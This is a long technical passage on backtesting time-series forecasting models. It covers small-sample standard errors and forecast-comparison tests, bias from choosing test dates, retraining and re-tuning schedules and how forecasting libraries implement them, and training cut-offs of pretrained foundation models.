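Suppose the errors in six rounds are 4, 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6. Their mean is 5, so the deviations are −1, −1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. We find γj by multiplying each pair of deviations that lie j rounds apart, adding up the products and dividing by six, the number of rounds.

| Lag | Sum of products | γ | Weight |
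|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.667 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.167 | 0.25 |

The long-run variance is 0.667 + 2 × (0.25 + 0 − 0.042) = 1.083, which gives a standard error of 0.42, compared with 0.37 from the usual formula. The corrected error is larger because neighbouring rounds are alike, so six of them contain less information than six unrelated ones.

### How far to trust it with six rounds

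If the same six errors came in the order 4, 6, 5, 5, 4, 6, the corrected standard error would fall from 0.42 to 0.12. The smaller standard error would be right if errors really did alternate like this, because high and low rounds would cancel out. But six errors are far too few to establish such a pattern.

The correction is also biased. The deviations from a sample mean always add up to zero, so every positive one has to be balanced by negative ones, and this pushes the estimated covariances down. For six rounds that are truly independent, the formula above gives a variance that averages 17/36 of the correct value, or 47 per cent. Drouin and colleagues describe their corrected errors as wider than uncorrected ones. That needn't be true with so few rounds. (They also mention choosing the number of lags automatically, which doesn't obviously fit with fixing it at three, so their exact calculation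 may differ from this one.)

One remedy is to keep the standard error and demand more of it. Analysts usually treat a result as significant at the 5 per cent level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, a package of forecast comparison tests, give a formula for a stricter threshold that allows for the error in the variance estimate:

1.96 + 2.9694b + 0.4160b² − 0.5324b³

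Here b is the number of lags plus one, divided by the number of observations. Three lags and six rounds give b = 4/6 and a threshold of 3.97, about twice the usual one. This is what it does to some of the CRPS results in *TACTiS*:

| Dataset and model | CRPS | Standard error | Range at ±1.96 | Range at ±3.97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, TACTiS | 0.052 | 0.006 | 0.040 to 0.064 | 0.028 to 0.076 |
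| Electricity, GPVar | 0.067 | 0.010 | 0.047 to 0.087 | 0.027 to 0.107 |
| FRED-MD, TACTiS | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0.028 to 0.068 | 0.008 to 0.088 |
| FRED-MD, TimeGrad | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.028 to 0.256 | −0.088 to 0.372 |

The last range includes negative values, which a CRPS can't take. Even the stricter threshold is approximate here, because the theory behind it applies to long series. Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, found that tests of this kind produce false alarms at about the intended rate with few forecasts, but six is a very small number even so.

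The Ibragimov-Müller test, which Shin and Schor's package includes, is simpler and suits this backtest better. It splits the results into blocks, averages each block and applies an ordinary t-test to the averages. The rounds are natural blocks, and six of them give five degrees of freedom and a threshold of 2.57 for the t-statistic. The test requires no covariance estimates, but it assumes that the rounds are independent of each other.

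### Testing the difference between two models

One model can be better than another even when their ranges overlap. Suppose model A has the round errors above and model B has 4.2, 4.4, 5.4, 5.2, 6.3 and 6.3. The averages are 5.0 and 5.3, each with a standard error of about 0.4, so the ranges overlap almost completely. Yet A has the lower error in every round. Most of the variation comes from some weeks being harder to forecast than others, which affects both models equally and cancels out when we subtract A's error from B's in each round. The six differences average 0.3 with an ordinary standard error of 0.037, which gives a t-statistic of 8.2.

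*TACTiS* reports no standard errors for differences, so its tables don't show how strong the evidence is that it beats GPVar on electricity. The difference could be real even though the ranges overlap.

The standard test for such differences comes from Diebold and Mariano (1995). For each forecast date, it takes the loss of one model minus the loss of the other, written d. Its statistic is

DM = √P × (mean of d) / σ

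where P is the number of forecasts and σ² is the long-run variance of d. The loss can be a squared error or a score such as the CRPS. In the original version, σ² includes covariances up to lag h − 1 at full weight, because forecasts h steps ahead overlap that far. This can fail badly in short tests. With the alternating errors above, three lags at full weight give a variance of −0.33, and a negative variance makes the statistic meaningless. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happens frequently with forecasts several steps ahead. Bartlett weights prevent it.

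*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), which compares machine-learning forecasts with a traditional economic model, is typical of current practice. It uses a Newey-West variance with h − 1 lags and an older small-sample correction, which multiplies the statistic by

√((P + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/P) / P)

That study has 204 to 208 forecasts. If a team applied the same method to 42 non-overlapping forecasts from TACTiS, h would be 1, counted in forecast dates. The test would then include no covariances, and the small-sample correction would lower the statistic by only 1.2 per cent. The method allows for overlapping outcomes but not for shared parameters, so it would treat the 42 forecasts as independent trials.

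Shin and Schor give an example of about this size, with 40 quarterly forecasts of American output growth. They compare the average forecast of a panel of professionals with a forecast of no change. The difference is significant under three standard tests but not under four tests designed for short samples. One standard test and one short-sample test produce almost identical statistics (2.24 and 2.26), but the standard threshold is 1.96 and the stricter one is about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the stricter tests when the two kinds disagree.

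The Diebold-Mariano test also assumes that the difference series is stationary, as *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) explains, and retraining can violate this assumption. If one model loses accuracy faster than the other after retraining, the average difference grows through each week and drops back when the models are retrained on Monday. Averaging over whole rounds removes this weekly pattern.

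The test can also miss a real difference that changes direction. If A is better by 1 in three rounds and worse by 1 in the next three, the average difference is zero. *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time* (2024) describes the Giacomini-Rossi fluctuation test, which calculates the statistic over a moving window of the test period. This test is better at detecting temporary advantages, although it is worse at detecting permanent ones. With six rounds, each window would contain two or three, so a plot of the differences by round is probably as informative.

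### Testing a method instead of a model

*The role of the information set for forecasting* (2014) reports that Diebold (2012) distinguishes three things a test might compare: models, forecasting methods, and forecasts themselves, however they were made. *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* shows why the distinction matters with an example adapted from Inoue and Rossi (2011).

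Suppose the daily change in some quantity averages 0.2, with independent noise of variance 1. One forecaster always predicts zero, and another predicts the average of the last R changes. The expected squared error is 1 + 0.2² = 1.04 for the first forecaster and 1 + 1/R for the second.

| Training window R | Predicting the average | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
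| 100 | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.04 |

A model with a constant correctly describes this series, and with unlimited training data it forecasts better than predicting zero. But with only ten days of training data, predicting zero is better because the estimate of the constant is too noisy.

An influential framework by West (1996) tests the last row by comparing the models at their population parameters, the values that training would reach with unlimited data. In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, Giacomini and White (2006) instead test the forecasts that the estimated parameters produce, so estimation error counts against a method. In the 2003 working-paper version, they call what they test the "forecasting method", which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the training window.

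This is the right question for a backtest with periodic retraining, because the utility will forecast with the estimates from last Monday's training, never with the population parameters. The retraining interval is therefore part of the method, just as the window is. West's question is better for an economist who wants to know whether a variable truly helps to predict inflation.

Giacomini and White's second change was to test not only which method was better on average but also whether anything known at the forecast origin predicts which will be better next time. They regress the loss differences on the known quantity, which could be the model's age. In the earlier example, the first model's error was 5 + 0.1a at age a and the second's was 5.2 + 0.02a. The difference is −0.2 + 0.08a, which changes sign at an age of 2.5 days. A utility that retrains both models weekly could therefore use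 the first for three days and the second for four. Its average error would be 5.21, compared with 5.26 for the better model alone. Even if age and weekday are tied together, this rule works as long as the utility keeps retraining on Mondays.

This theory only partly supports the TACTiS design, because Giacomini and White require a training window of limited length and Drouin and colleagues use an expanding one. The difference hardly matters in practice over six weeks of hourly data, but a test over many years should use a sliding window if it relies on Giacomini and White's result.

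*Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?* raises the other objection, proving that the conditional null hypothesis can't hold when the training window slides. In the example above, the two methods are equally good on average with R = 25. But predicting the average is better on a day when the latest 25 changes average exactly 0.2, and predicting zero is better on a day when they average −0.3, so the methods can't be equally good every day. This is a bigger problem for the conditional test than for the simple comparison of averages, which is the version most backtests need.

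### Choosing the dates after seeing the results

All these tests assume that the tester chose the dates without looking at the results. In *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, Hansen and Timmermann (2012) compare a simple regression with one that has an extra, useless variable, and let the tester try every starting date for the test between 10 and 90 per cent of the way through the data. They calculate that the tester then finds a significant improvement 15 per cent of the time, although the test's nominal false-alarm rate is 5 per cent. Trying only the dates between 80 and 90 per cent still raises the rate above 10 per cent. The rate also rises with the number of useless variables.

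Inoue and Rossi found a similar problem with searching over training windows. In simulations with 200 observations, trying every window from 30 to 170 and reporting the best one produced false alarms in 17.5 to 25.3 per cent of cases, depending on the test. Trying only a handful of windows still produced them in more than 13 per cent of cases.

Both papers offer corrected tests. Hansen and Timmermann take the smallest p-value over all the starting dates and require it to be about 1 per cent or lower, which keeps the true rate of false positives at 5 per cent. Inoue and Rossi use either the largest or the average statistic over a range of windows. They point out that a single arbitrary window can also hide a real effect. When they applied their tests to exchange rates, they found more evidence that economic models beat a forecast of no change than a fixed 120-month window had shown. Most of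 this evidence came from shorter windows.

Fixing the calendar in advance makes these corrections unnecessary, but it doesn't make a short test more powerful. Hansen and Timmermann show that a test is most likely to detect a real improvement when it starts early and covers a long period, whereas the electricity backtest covers only the last six weeks. They also warn that a research community can collectively search over split dates even if each researcher tries only one, because people copy the splits that gave interesting results.

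### Dividing the computing budget

Suppose the team runs B rounds, trains K networks with different random seeds in each, and makes F forecasts per round. Let W be the variance between weeks, T the variance from luck in training and D the variance from day to day. If these are independent, then

variance of the average = W/B + T/(B × K) + D/(B × F)

Extra seeds reduce only the second term and extra forecasts only the third. Extra rounds reduce all three. With invented values of W = 1, T = 1 and D = 7:

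| Design | B | K | F | Trainings | Forecast runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACTiS schedule | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 42 | 0.71 |
| Twice the rounds | 12 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 84 | 0.50 |
| Twice the seeds | 6 | 2 | 7 | 12 | 84 | 0.65 |
| Twice the forecasts | 6 | 1 | 14 | 6 | 84 | 0.65 |

For a given number of trainings, one seed in each of many rounds always beats several seeds in fewer rounds. The gain in the last row is probably too high, because fourteen 24-hour forecasts in one week would overlap.

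Training with more random seeds becomes worthwhile when there isn't enough data to add more rounds. Doubling the number of FRED-MD rounds would move the first cut-off back six years and leave less history for the tuning search. The team could instead train more networks at the existing cut-offs. Even with plenty of data, it helps to train two or three networks in a few of the rounds, because otherwise the team can't tell whether a large error came from an unlucky training run or a week that was hard to forecast.

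The best number of forecasts per round depends on what they cost. If one training costs c and one forecast costs f, the most efficient number with a single seed is

F = √(D × c / ((W + T) × f))

With the values above, and if training takes ten times as much computation as a forecast, this gives 5.9, so a team that forecasts daily may as well test every day. If a forecast takes as much computation as training, as it might for a model that samples many possible futures, the result is 1.9. Making two forecasts a week instead of seven, and using the saved computation for more rounds, would then lower the variance by about 31 per cent. The team should vary the two days from week to week so that the backtest still covers every model age.

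None of this reduces the effect of luck on which configuration the search picks. The team can get a rough idea of that effect by splitting the 50 configurations at random into two groups of 25 and running the backtest with the winner of each. One of the two will be the overall winner, so only the other needs an extra backtest, which takes six retrainings. However, both groups share the same validation week. A complete second search would take 250 trainings, enough for almost five years of weekly rounds.

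## How the design compares with rolling-origin, walk-forward and other evaluations

Three counts describe the schedule of almost any backtest: the number of hyperparameter searches, the number of times the tester trains the chosen configuration, and the number of forecast dates. For the TACTiS electricity data, the counts are 1, 6 and 42. The table below keeps the 42 daily forecasts and varies the other two counts, with 250 trainings per search as before.

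The last column gives the average error in an invented example, where a utility's forecast error is 5 right after a search and a training. The error then grows by 0.1 for each day since the last training and by another 0.02 for each day since the last search.

| Scheme | Searches | Retrainings | Forecast dates | Total trainings | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train once | 1 | 1 | 42 | 251 | 7.46 |
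| Separate schedules, as in TACTiS | 1 | 6 | 42 | 256 | 5.71 |
| Retrain at every origin | 1 | 42 | 42 | 292 | 5.41 |
| Re-tune at every weekly retraining | 6 | 6 | 42 | 1,506 | 5.36 |
| Re-tune at every origin | 42 | 42 | 42 | 10,542 | 5.00 |

Every row uses the same kind of model. If the utility tunes once and retrains weekly, its average error over these six weeks will be 5.71. A tester who trained only once would overstate this error by 31 per cent, and one who re-tuned every day would understate it by 12 per cent.

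The order of the rows depends on the invented figures. If hyperparameters aged half as fast, daily retraining would beat weekly re-tuning. The example also assumes that a new search always helps, which the evidence on re-tuning doesn't support.

### What each schedule imitates

Training once is the right test for a model that nobody will retrain, such as one built into a heat pump's controller. If a model will be retrained and its accuracy declines with age, training it only once makes it look worse than it would be in use. The distortion grows with the length of the test, because the model's average age is about 20 days in a six-week test and 182 days in a one-year test. The whole score also depends on one training run, which may happen to be unusually good or bad.

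Retraining at every origin suits electricity price forecasters whose models take seconds or minutes to fit. For a utility that retrains weekly, it would measure only how accurate a model is just after training. The score would also vary less than the utility's own results, because it averages over 42 training runs instead of six.

Re-tuning at every retraining suits a backtest for a team whose automated pipeline tunes and retrains the model from scratch each week. For a utility that tunes only once, it could overestimate or underestimate forecast accuracy. The backtested model has more recent settings than the utility's model would, but it becomes less accurate whenever noise in the validation scores makes the search switch to a worse configuration.

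Re-tuning at every origin is realistic for programs like Auto-ARIMA, which choose the model's form each time they fit it, but impractical for a neural network. If every training ran to the three-day limit in *TACTiS*, the 10,542 trainings needed to re-tune at every origin would take almost 87 years of machine time, compared with about two years for the separate schedules.

### Rolling origins and the econometricians' schemes

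Rolling-origin evaluation specifies only the number of forecast dates. Tashman recommended recalibrating the model as the origin moves, so the textbook version retrains at every origin. The TACTiS backtest is also a rolling-origin evaluation, but it retrains only at every seventh origin.

Econometricians name their schemes after the data used for estimation. Suppose R observations are available before the first forecast. In the *fixed* scheme, they estimate the parameters once, on those R observations. In the *rolling* scheme, they re-estimate the parameters at each origin on the latest R observations, and in the *recursive* scheme, they do so on all observations so far.

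The fixed scheme therefore trains the model once, while the rolling and recursive schemes retrain it at every origin. Each name combines two choices, how often to retrain and how much of the past to keep. None of the three describes a model that retrains weekly on all past data, as the networks in *TACTiS* do. Economists seldom needed such a name, because a regression on a few hundred quarterly observations is quick to fit.

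The number of searches depends on how the economist chooses the model's form. If she fixes the number of lags in advance, she runs at most one search. If she uses a statistical criterion to reselect the lags at every origin, she runs as many searches as forecasts, although each may involve only a dozen small regressions.

### Walk-forward optimisation in trading

Traders developed a stricter method called *walk-forward* analysis, which Robert Pardo described in a 1992 book on designing trading systems. The trader finds the best settings for a trading rule on one stretch of prices and tests them on the next. She then moves both stretches forward by the length of the test stretch and repeats the process. Finally, she joins the results from all the test stretches into one record.

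Suppose the rule compares today's price with a moving average, and the trader has to choose the average's length. She picks the length that performed best from January to March and trades with it in April, then picks the length that performed best from February to April and trades with it in May. A year of data gives nine optimisations and nine test months, or about 190 trading days.

Pardo's method re-optimises at every step, but a step can contain many trading days, so the method belongs with re-tuning at every retraining in the table above. It would belong in the last row only if each test stretch lasted one day.

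A moving-average rule has no parameters left to train once the trader has chosen the length of the average, so searching and training are the same process. Trying 50 lengths takes 50 quick passes over three months of prices, so traders can search at every step. Searching at every step with the TACTiS networks would take 1,506 training runs for six weeks of tests.

The joined record measures the performance of optimising every month, not of any particular moving average, because the average's length may change from month to month. Three months is a short history, so some of those changes will be due to chance. Walk-forward analysis correctly includes their effects in the record, but it doesn't correct for the bias introduced if the trader tries several lengths for the optimisation window and reports the best record.

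### Nested schemes and yearly refitting

Machine-learning models in finance have both hyperparameters and parameters, so researchers can nest one walk-forward evaluation inside another. At each outer step, the inner walk-forward ranks hyperparameter configurations on splits within the past data. Researchers then train the best configuration on that past data and use it to forecast the next period. With 50 configurations and ten inner splits, each outer step requires 501 training runs, and six steps require 3,006.

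Of the recent finance papers described earlier, *Smart Predict--then--Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* tunes, retrains and forecasts the same number of times, while *Agentic Empirical Asset Pricing* tunes less often than it retrains, which is closer to the TACTiS design.

Giving each step its own schedule is an older practice than either. In *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning*, Gu, Kelly and Xiu (2020) forecast the monthly returns of American shares from 1987 to 2016. They refit their models once a year instead of monthly, partly to save computation and partly because most of their inputs change only once a year. This gives 360 forecast dates but only 30 rounds of refitting.

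They choose the hyperparameters again for each test year. For the first, they train on 1957 to 1974 and compare settings on 1975 to 1986. Each year after that, they add a year to the training data and move the twelve-year validation window forward by one year. Over the 30 test years, they therefore tune each model 30 times, retrain it 30 times and forecast with it 360 times.

Gu and his co-authors make nearly the opposite compromise to *TACTiS*, which trains on data right up to the cut-off but with settings that may be years old. They choose new settings every year, but their parameters come from data that end twelve years before the test year begins. A long validation window makes sense for share returns, which are so noisy that settings chosen on a short one would be almost random. Retraining each model with its chosen settings on all the data up to the test year would have closed the gap,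 and would have required only one extra training per model per year.

### Data streams and single-split benchmarks

Researchers who study data streams usually use *test-then-train* evaluation, also called prequential evaluation. The model predicts each new case, the tester scores the prediction, and the model learns from that case before the next one arrives. Six weeks of hourly data would require 1,008 predictions and 1,008 updates.

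Those counts are similar to those for retraining at every origin, but each update makes only a small adjustment to the existing parameters, while a retraining may go through the whole history many times. The method imitates a system that learns continuously, so its score is weak evidence of how well a network would forecast if a utility left it unchanged for a week.

When forecasts are for more than one step ahead, the tester must also withhold each case until its outcome is known, as with any other training example.

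Many benchmarks for neural networks are at the other extreme, with one data split, one training run, and a forecast origin that moves across the test period. The electricity test in *Unified Training of Universal Time Series Forecasting Transformers*, for example, has at most one tuning run, one training run and seven forecast origins. Such a test takes little computation, and on any given date all the models are the same age.

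Comparing models at equal ages doesn't guarantee a fair ranking. In the earlier example, two models that age at different speeds had almost the same error when retrained weekly. When they are trained once and forecast for six weeks, the faster-ageing model looks much worse, with an average error of 7.05 against 5.61.

### The same words for different schemes

The names of evaluation methods don't reliably show what a tester did. Pardo uses "walk-forward" to mean searching for settings again at every step. Macroforecast's *refit_policy*, which documents a Python package for economic forecasting, describes the "standard walk-forward protocol" as refitting the model at every origin, whether or not the settings change. Skforecast's *Backtesting*, which documents another Python library, uses the term for retraining on a sliding window.

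Sources use "fixed" and "rolling" even less consistently. Tashman uses "fixed origin" to mean that all the forecasts start from one date. In skforecast's guide, the same term refers to the start of the training data, so it describes an expanding window with a forecast origin that moves. In econometrics, a fixed scheme never re-estimates the parameters, but the *Fixed window approach* in the R package described by Häußer (2026) uses a window of fixed length that moves forward.

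Ashok and colleagues describe the TACTiS protocol as a rolling-window evaluation, although the original networks train on an expanding window. The forecasting firm Nixtla also mixes the terms in its documentation. Its tutorials describe time series cross-validation as a sliding window, but the function in its *MLForecast* trains on an expanding window unless the user sets a maximum length.

Readers can't infer the schedules from a label such as "walk-forward", so authors should state how many times they tuned, retrained and forecast, as well as the training window and the horizon. This fits in less than two lines: "One search, retraining every Monday on all past data, 24-hour forecasts every midnight for six weeks."

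### Settings in common software

Most forecasting libraries can reproduce the separate schedules, but their defaults are often different. The table shows how to set up weekly retraining with daily 24-hour forecasts on hourly data, and which schedule each library uses by default.

| Library | Settings for the TACTiS electricity schedule | Default schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Merlion | *retrain_freq* = 7 days, *horizon* = 24 hours | Train once |
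| skforecast | *steps* = 24, *refit* = 7 | Train once (2024 version) |
| Darts | *forecast_horizon* = 24, *stride* = 24, *retrain* = 7 | Retrain at every time step |
| MLForecast | *h* = 24, *n_windows* = 42, *refit* = 7 | Retrain for every forecast |
| NeuralForecast | *h* = 24, *step_size* = 24, *n_windows* = 42, *refit* = 7 | Train once |
| macroforecast | *horizon* = 24, *step* = 24, *retrain_every* = 7, *retune_every* = 42 | Re-tune and retrain at every origin |

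The function signature in skforecast's *model_selection* sets a sliding training window by default, while Merlion, Darts, MLForecast and macroforecast default to an expanding one.

Only macroforecast has a setting for the search schedule. With the other libraries, the user typically runs one search before the backtest. Those libraries don't check which data the search used, so if the user passes the whole series to the search function, the hyperparameters will depend on the test weeks.

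The developers of skforecast ran the first three schemes of this section's opening table, with two extra retraining intervals, on one series with 24-hour forecasts:

| Retraining | Time in seconds | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.4 | 262.5 |
| Every 30 days | 4.0 | 263.4 |
| Every 14 days | 6.3 | 262.5 |
| Every 7 days | 11.1 | 261.4 |
| Every day | 69.1 | 258.3 |

The times fit the formula for computing time well. Compared with never retraining, weekly retraining adds 9.7 seconds. Daily retraining trains the model seven times as often and adds 67.7 seconds, which is seven times as much. Daily retraining takes 49 times as long as training once but lowers the error by only 1.6 per cent.

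An older edition of skforecast's *Backtesting* had the same figures and concluded that the extra time spent retraining did not reduce error. The current edition says only that it does not necessarily reduce error, which fits the figures better. Retraining every 30 days did slightly worse than never retraining, so differences of about a point may be noise. The guide gives no standard errors for judging the four-point gain from daily retraining.

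On this series, the choice of scheme would hardly have changed the score. It mattered a little more in another example, which used 77 months of Australian spending on corticosteroid drugs. Retraining before every third forecast instead of before every forecast raised the mean squared error by 6 per cent, or the root mean squared error by about 3 per cent. That test compares three trainings with eight over only eight forecasts, so it is weak evidence too.

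### Defaults that change the test

Nixtla's two libraries both have a *refit* setting, but with opposite defaults. MLForecast, which runs models such as boosted trees, retrains for every forecast. NeuralForecast trains once, and Nixtla's *Cross validation* notes that this differs from other libraries. A user who compares boosted trees with a neural network on the default settings therefore retrains the trees every day but trains the network only once. In the ageing example, that difference alone would separate two identical models by 5.00 to 7.05.

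Nixtla's StatsForecast version of the tutorial, also called *Cross validation*, explains how to set the number and spacing of the forecasts but doesn't mention retraining, so users have to look elsewhere to find out which scheme they have run.

Users can also mistake the unit of the retraining interval. In skforecast, Darts and both Nixtla libraries, the interval is a number of forecasts, so 7 means a week only if the model forecasts once a day. If a user switches to hourly forecasts and leaves the setting at 7, the model retrains every seven hours, or 144 times in six weeks instead of six. Merlion avoids this problem by measuring the interval in time, but it treats a plain number for the horizon as seconds, so 24 hours is written as 86,400.

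Merlion's forecast horizon defaults to the retraining interval, and the time between forecasts defaults to the horizon, according to its developer, Salesforce. Someone who sets only weekly retraining therefore gets one seven-day forecast each week, and the model never forecasts with old parameters. Merlion also accepts separate options for the first training and for later retrainings. A team could use them to apply early stopping before τ1 and a fixed training length afterwards, as Drouin and colleagues do.

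The *gap* setting in skforecast leaves a number of steps between the latest data and the first scored forecast. This excludes recent observations from the context as well as from training, so the setting can represent a reporting delay but not a model that takes three days to train and still receives yesterday's demand.

#### Darts

Darts, a library from the Swiss company Unit8, has more options than most libraries, so users can make more kinds of mistakes. Unit8's *Fast Fourier Transform* documents the backtest function for one model and includes rules for other kinds of model.

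By default, the function forecasts one step ahead from every time step and retrains the model each time, which means 1,008 trainings on six weeks of hourly data. Turning retraining off can cause a worse problem. The user then supplies a trained model, and unless she also sets a start date, the forecasts begin at the first point where the model has enough context. If she trained the model on the earlier part of the same series, many of the scored forecasts are for its training data. Setting the start to τ1 prevents this.

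Darts also trains and tests on each series separately in a backtest unless the user sets *apply_globally*. A global network for 321 electricity series would train on each series alone at every cut-off, so six rounds would take 1,926 trainings instead of six. This wastes computation and tests a local model when the utility would use a global one.

The *retrain* setting accepts a function as well as a number, so the user can backtest a rule that triggers retraining. At each step, Unit8's code passes the function the date, the series up to that date and the covariates, but not the model's past errors. A detector that monitors the series itself, like the one tested at ING, can easily be used as this function. For a trigger based on forecast errors, the user has to record the errors separately and allow for the delay before each outcome arrives. Some models in the library must be retrained every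 time, so they can't use a trigger.

Another option, *val_length*, reserves a stretch of data after each training set for validation. Setting it to one week reproduces the early stopping that Ashok and colleagues use at every retraining.

#### AutoGluon

AutoGluon, an open-source program that trains and combines many models automatically, has a setting called *refit_every_n_windows*. It controls how often models are retrained across the validation windows within a single call to the training function, *TimeSeriesPredictor.fit*. It does not schedule retraining in a backtest. The setting has no effect by default because there is only one validation window.

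To backtest AutoGluon properly, the user has to write a loop that calls the training function at every cut-off. Each call compares the models again and recalculates how to combine them, so six weekly calls count as re-tuning at every retraining, even if the user never asked for a hyperparameter search. By default, AutoGluon also holds back the newest data for validation, so the individual models don't train on it unless the user turns on *refit_full*.

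The tutorial in AutoGluon's *Forecasting Time Series* also shows how to score a trained predictor at several cut-offs. In the example, the user removes the last 48 hours of each series, trains on the rest, and then scores three consecutive 48-hour windows that end with the last hour. Only the final window lies outside the training data. The middle one is the stretch that AutoGluon used for validation, and the earliest one was in the training set. To test on all three, the user should remove 144 hours before training instead of 48. (The printed loop also needs a small correction before Python will run it.)

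#### Searching more often than training

macroforecast's *Windows* guide gives an example labelled annual retraining with quarterly re-tuning. It sets *retrain_every* to 12 months and *retune_every* to 3, but keeps an option that permits re-tuning only when the model also retrains, so the model re-tunes once a year. Over the guide's 420 monthly origins, this produces 35 searches instead of the 140 that quarterly re-tuning would require.

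Turning the option off wouldn't help. In macroforecast's published basic loop, a search stores new hyperparameters, but the model doesn't use them until its next training. Each January's search would replace the settings found the previous April, July and October before any model trained with them, so 105 of the 140 searches would be wasted.

For most models, the number of useful hyperparameter searches can't exceed the number of trainings, whatever software the team uses. A larger network or a different set of lags needs new parameters, so a new search can't affect the forecasts until the team retrains the model.

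Intervals that don't divide evenly are riskier. If a user retrains every 12 months and schedules a tuning search every 8, but searches happen only when both are due, the model re-tunes every 24 months. The package can print the plan for every origin, with columns that show where it will retrain and re-tune. Users should check those columns before starting a long run.

Its preprocessing also has a separate schedule, which by default updates at every origin. This is harmless if the scaling uses only the data on which the current model was trained. If the user lets the scaling use all the data available at each origin, the scaled inputs can change meaning while the model stays the same. In the small town's data, the heatwave changes the scaled value of 104 from 1 to 0.4 overnight, but a model trained the day before still treats 0.4 as a low value. Updating the scaling only at retraining keeps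 it consistent with the model.

### Is one early search enough?

The strongest practical reason to search once is that it saves computation, which a team could use for a longer test or more datasets. A single early search also resembles the practice of many teams, who spend weeks choosing a configuration before launch and then keep it through routine retraining.

Tuning once also makes the data rules easier to follow. All the test outcomes come after τ1, so the team can finish the search and save the settings before the backtest starts. With six searches, each has its own cut-off, and the team could mistakenly give any of them later data.

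Further searches may also bring little benefit. According to the AutoGluon tutorial, tuning takes much more time and often brings only modest gains. If the first search barely improves on the default settings, repeating it a few weeks later is unlikely to help much. This argument is weaker for the TACTiS networks, because their search starts from random configurations instead of defaults that developers have already refined.

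Hyperparameters can, however, become outdated even if the series behaves as before. With an expanding window, a team that starts with two years of history has twice as much data after two years of testing. A small network that was the safe choice at τ1 may by then be too small to benefit from the extra data. Searching for hyperparameters only once would make the network look worse than it would be for a firm that reviewed its settings each year. It could also distort comparisons with Auto-ARIMA, which adapts its form to the longer history at every fit.

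The score also depends on one search, and a longer test doesn't average out its luck. Take the earlier variance example, in which six rounds gave a standard error of 0.71, and suppose that luck in the search adds a variance of 0.5 to the average. For independent searches, that part of the variance is 0.5 divided by their number:

| Design | Searches | Rounds | Total trainings | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
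| TACTiS schedule | 1 | 6 | 256 | 1.00 |
| A year of weekly rounds | 1 | 52 | 302 | 0.75 |
| Re-tuning in every round | 6 | 6 | 1,506 | 0.76 |

Extending the test to a year improves precision slightly more than re-tuning in every round and requires a fifth as many trainings. But with one search, the standard error cannot fall below 0.71, no matter how many years the test covers. Successive searches share most of their training data, so the figure for six searches is probably optimistic.

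Whether that luck should count as error depends on the question. A utility that has already chosen its configuration only needs to know how well that configuration will forecast. A researcher who claims that one type of network is better than another needs the result to hold for other searches as well. *TACTiS* makes this kind of claim, so its single search is a more serious weakness than it would be in a utility's backtest.

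A sensible rule is to run as many searches in the backtest as the firm would have run over the same period. For a six-week test, that is usually one. If the firm reviews its settings every January and retrains weekly, a three-year backtest needs three searches and 156 retrainings. That makes 906 trainings, compared with 406 if there were only one search. Also running the first search's settings through all three years would take another 104 trainings and show whether the later searches had improved the forecasts.

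## Pretrained models whose training cut-off someone else has set

In the backtests so far, the team has trained its own model, but it can also download a *time series foundation model*, a network that a developer has already trained on a large collection of series from many fields. It can forecast a new series from its recent history without further training, which forecasters call "zero-shot" use. Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model* describes one built into a database, so users don't have to create or train a model themselves.

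### What remains of the three schedules

A utility that downloads its model needs none of the 256 trainings in the TACTiS electricity schedule, only the 42 daily forecasts, each with updated context. These forecasts can take very little computation. In *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, Nicolaysen (2026) forecasts the carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. On a small Apple computer, three pretrained models took between 0.14 and 1.8 seconds to forecast all nine zones, while fitting a single SARIMA model (ARIMA with a seasonal pattern) took 17.8 seconds.

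A utility that uses a pretrained model may still do some retraining and tuning. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the utility's own data, is retraining with a warm start. Choosing which model to download is a form of tuning. If the utility tests six pretrained models on data from 2025 and reports the best score, that score is too optimistic for the same reason that the best validation score among 50 configurations is.

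The developer also decides when a new version appears. According to *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026), Google released TimesFM-2.5 in September 2025 and TimesFM-3 on 31 August 2026. A utility that always used the latest version would have replaced its parameters about once a year, and a realistic backtest would switch versions on those dates. Running TimesFM-3 on data from 2025 shows how well today's model forecasts such a year, but not how the utility would have done in 2025, when the model didn't exist.

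### The cut-off that now matters

Let P be the latest date in the pretraining data. The ordering rule requires P to be no later than the first forecast origin, because every forecast uses the same parameters. Fine-tuning at τi doesn't fix a violation, because the parameters still depend on everything up to P.

Often nobody outside the developer knows P. Mistral AI released its Timestral models on 15 October 2026, and Nicolaysen found neither the training data nor a cut-off in their repository. The model card in Google Research's *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)* lists Wikipedia page views up to November 2023, Google search trends up to the end of 2022, and a large public collection with no date given. P is the latest date across all the sources, so one undated source leaves it unknown.

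The tester can safely use the release date in place of the training cut-off, because a model can't have trained on data recorded after its release. This works only if the tester records the exact version, as Nicolaysen does, since a developer could replace the model file later.

### Test series in the pretraining data

The simplest form of leakage is pretraining on the test series themselves. Meyer and colleagues traced how the developers of 22 foundation models had used 401 datasets. All but 6 per cent of the datasets had been used to train or fine-tune at least one of the models. Australian electricity demand, for example, was training data for some models and a test of zero-shot forecasting for others.

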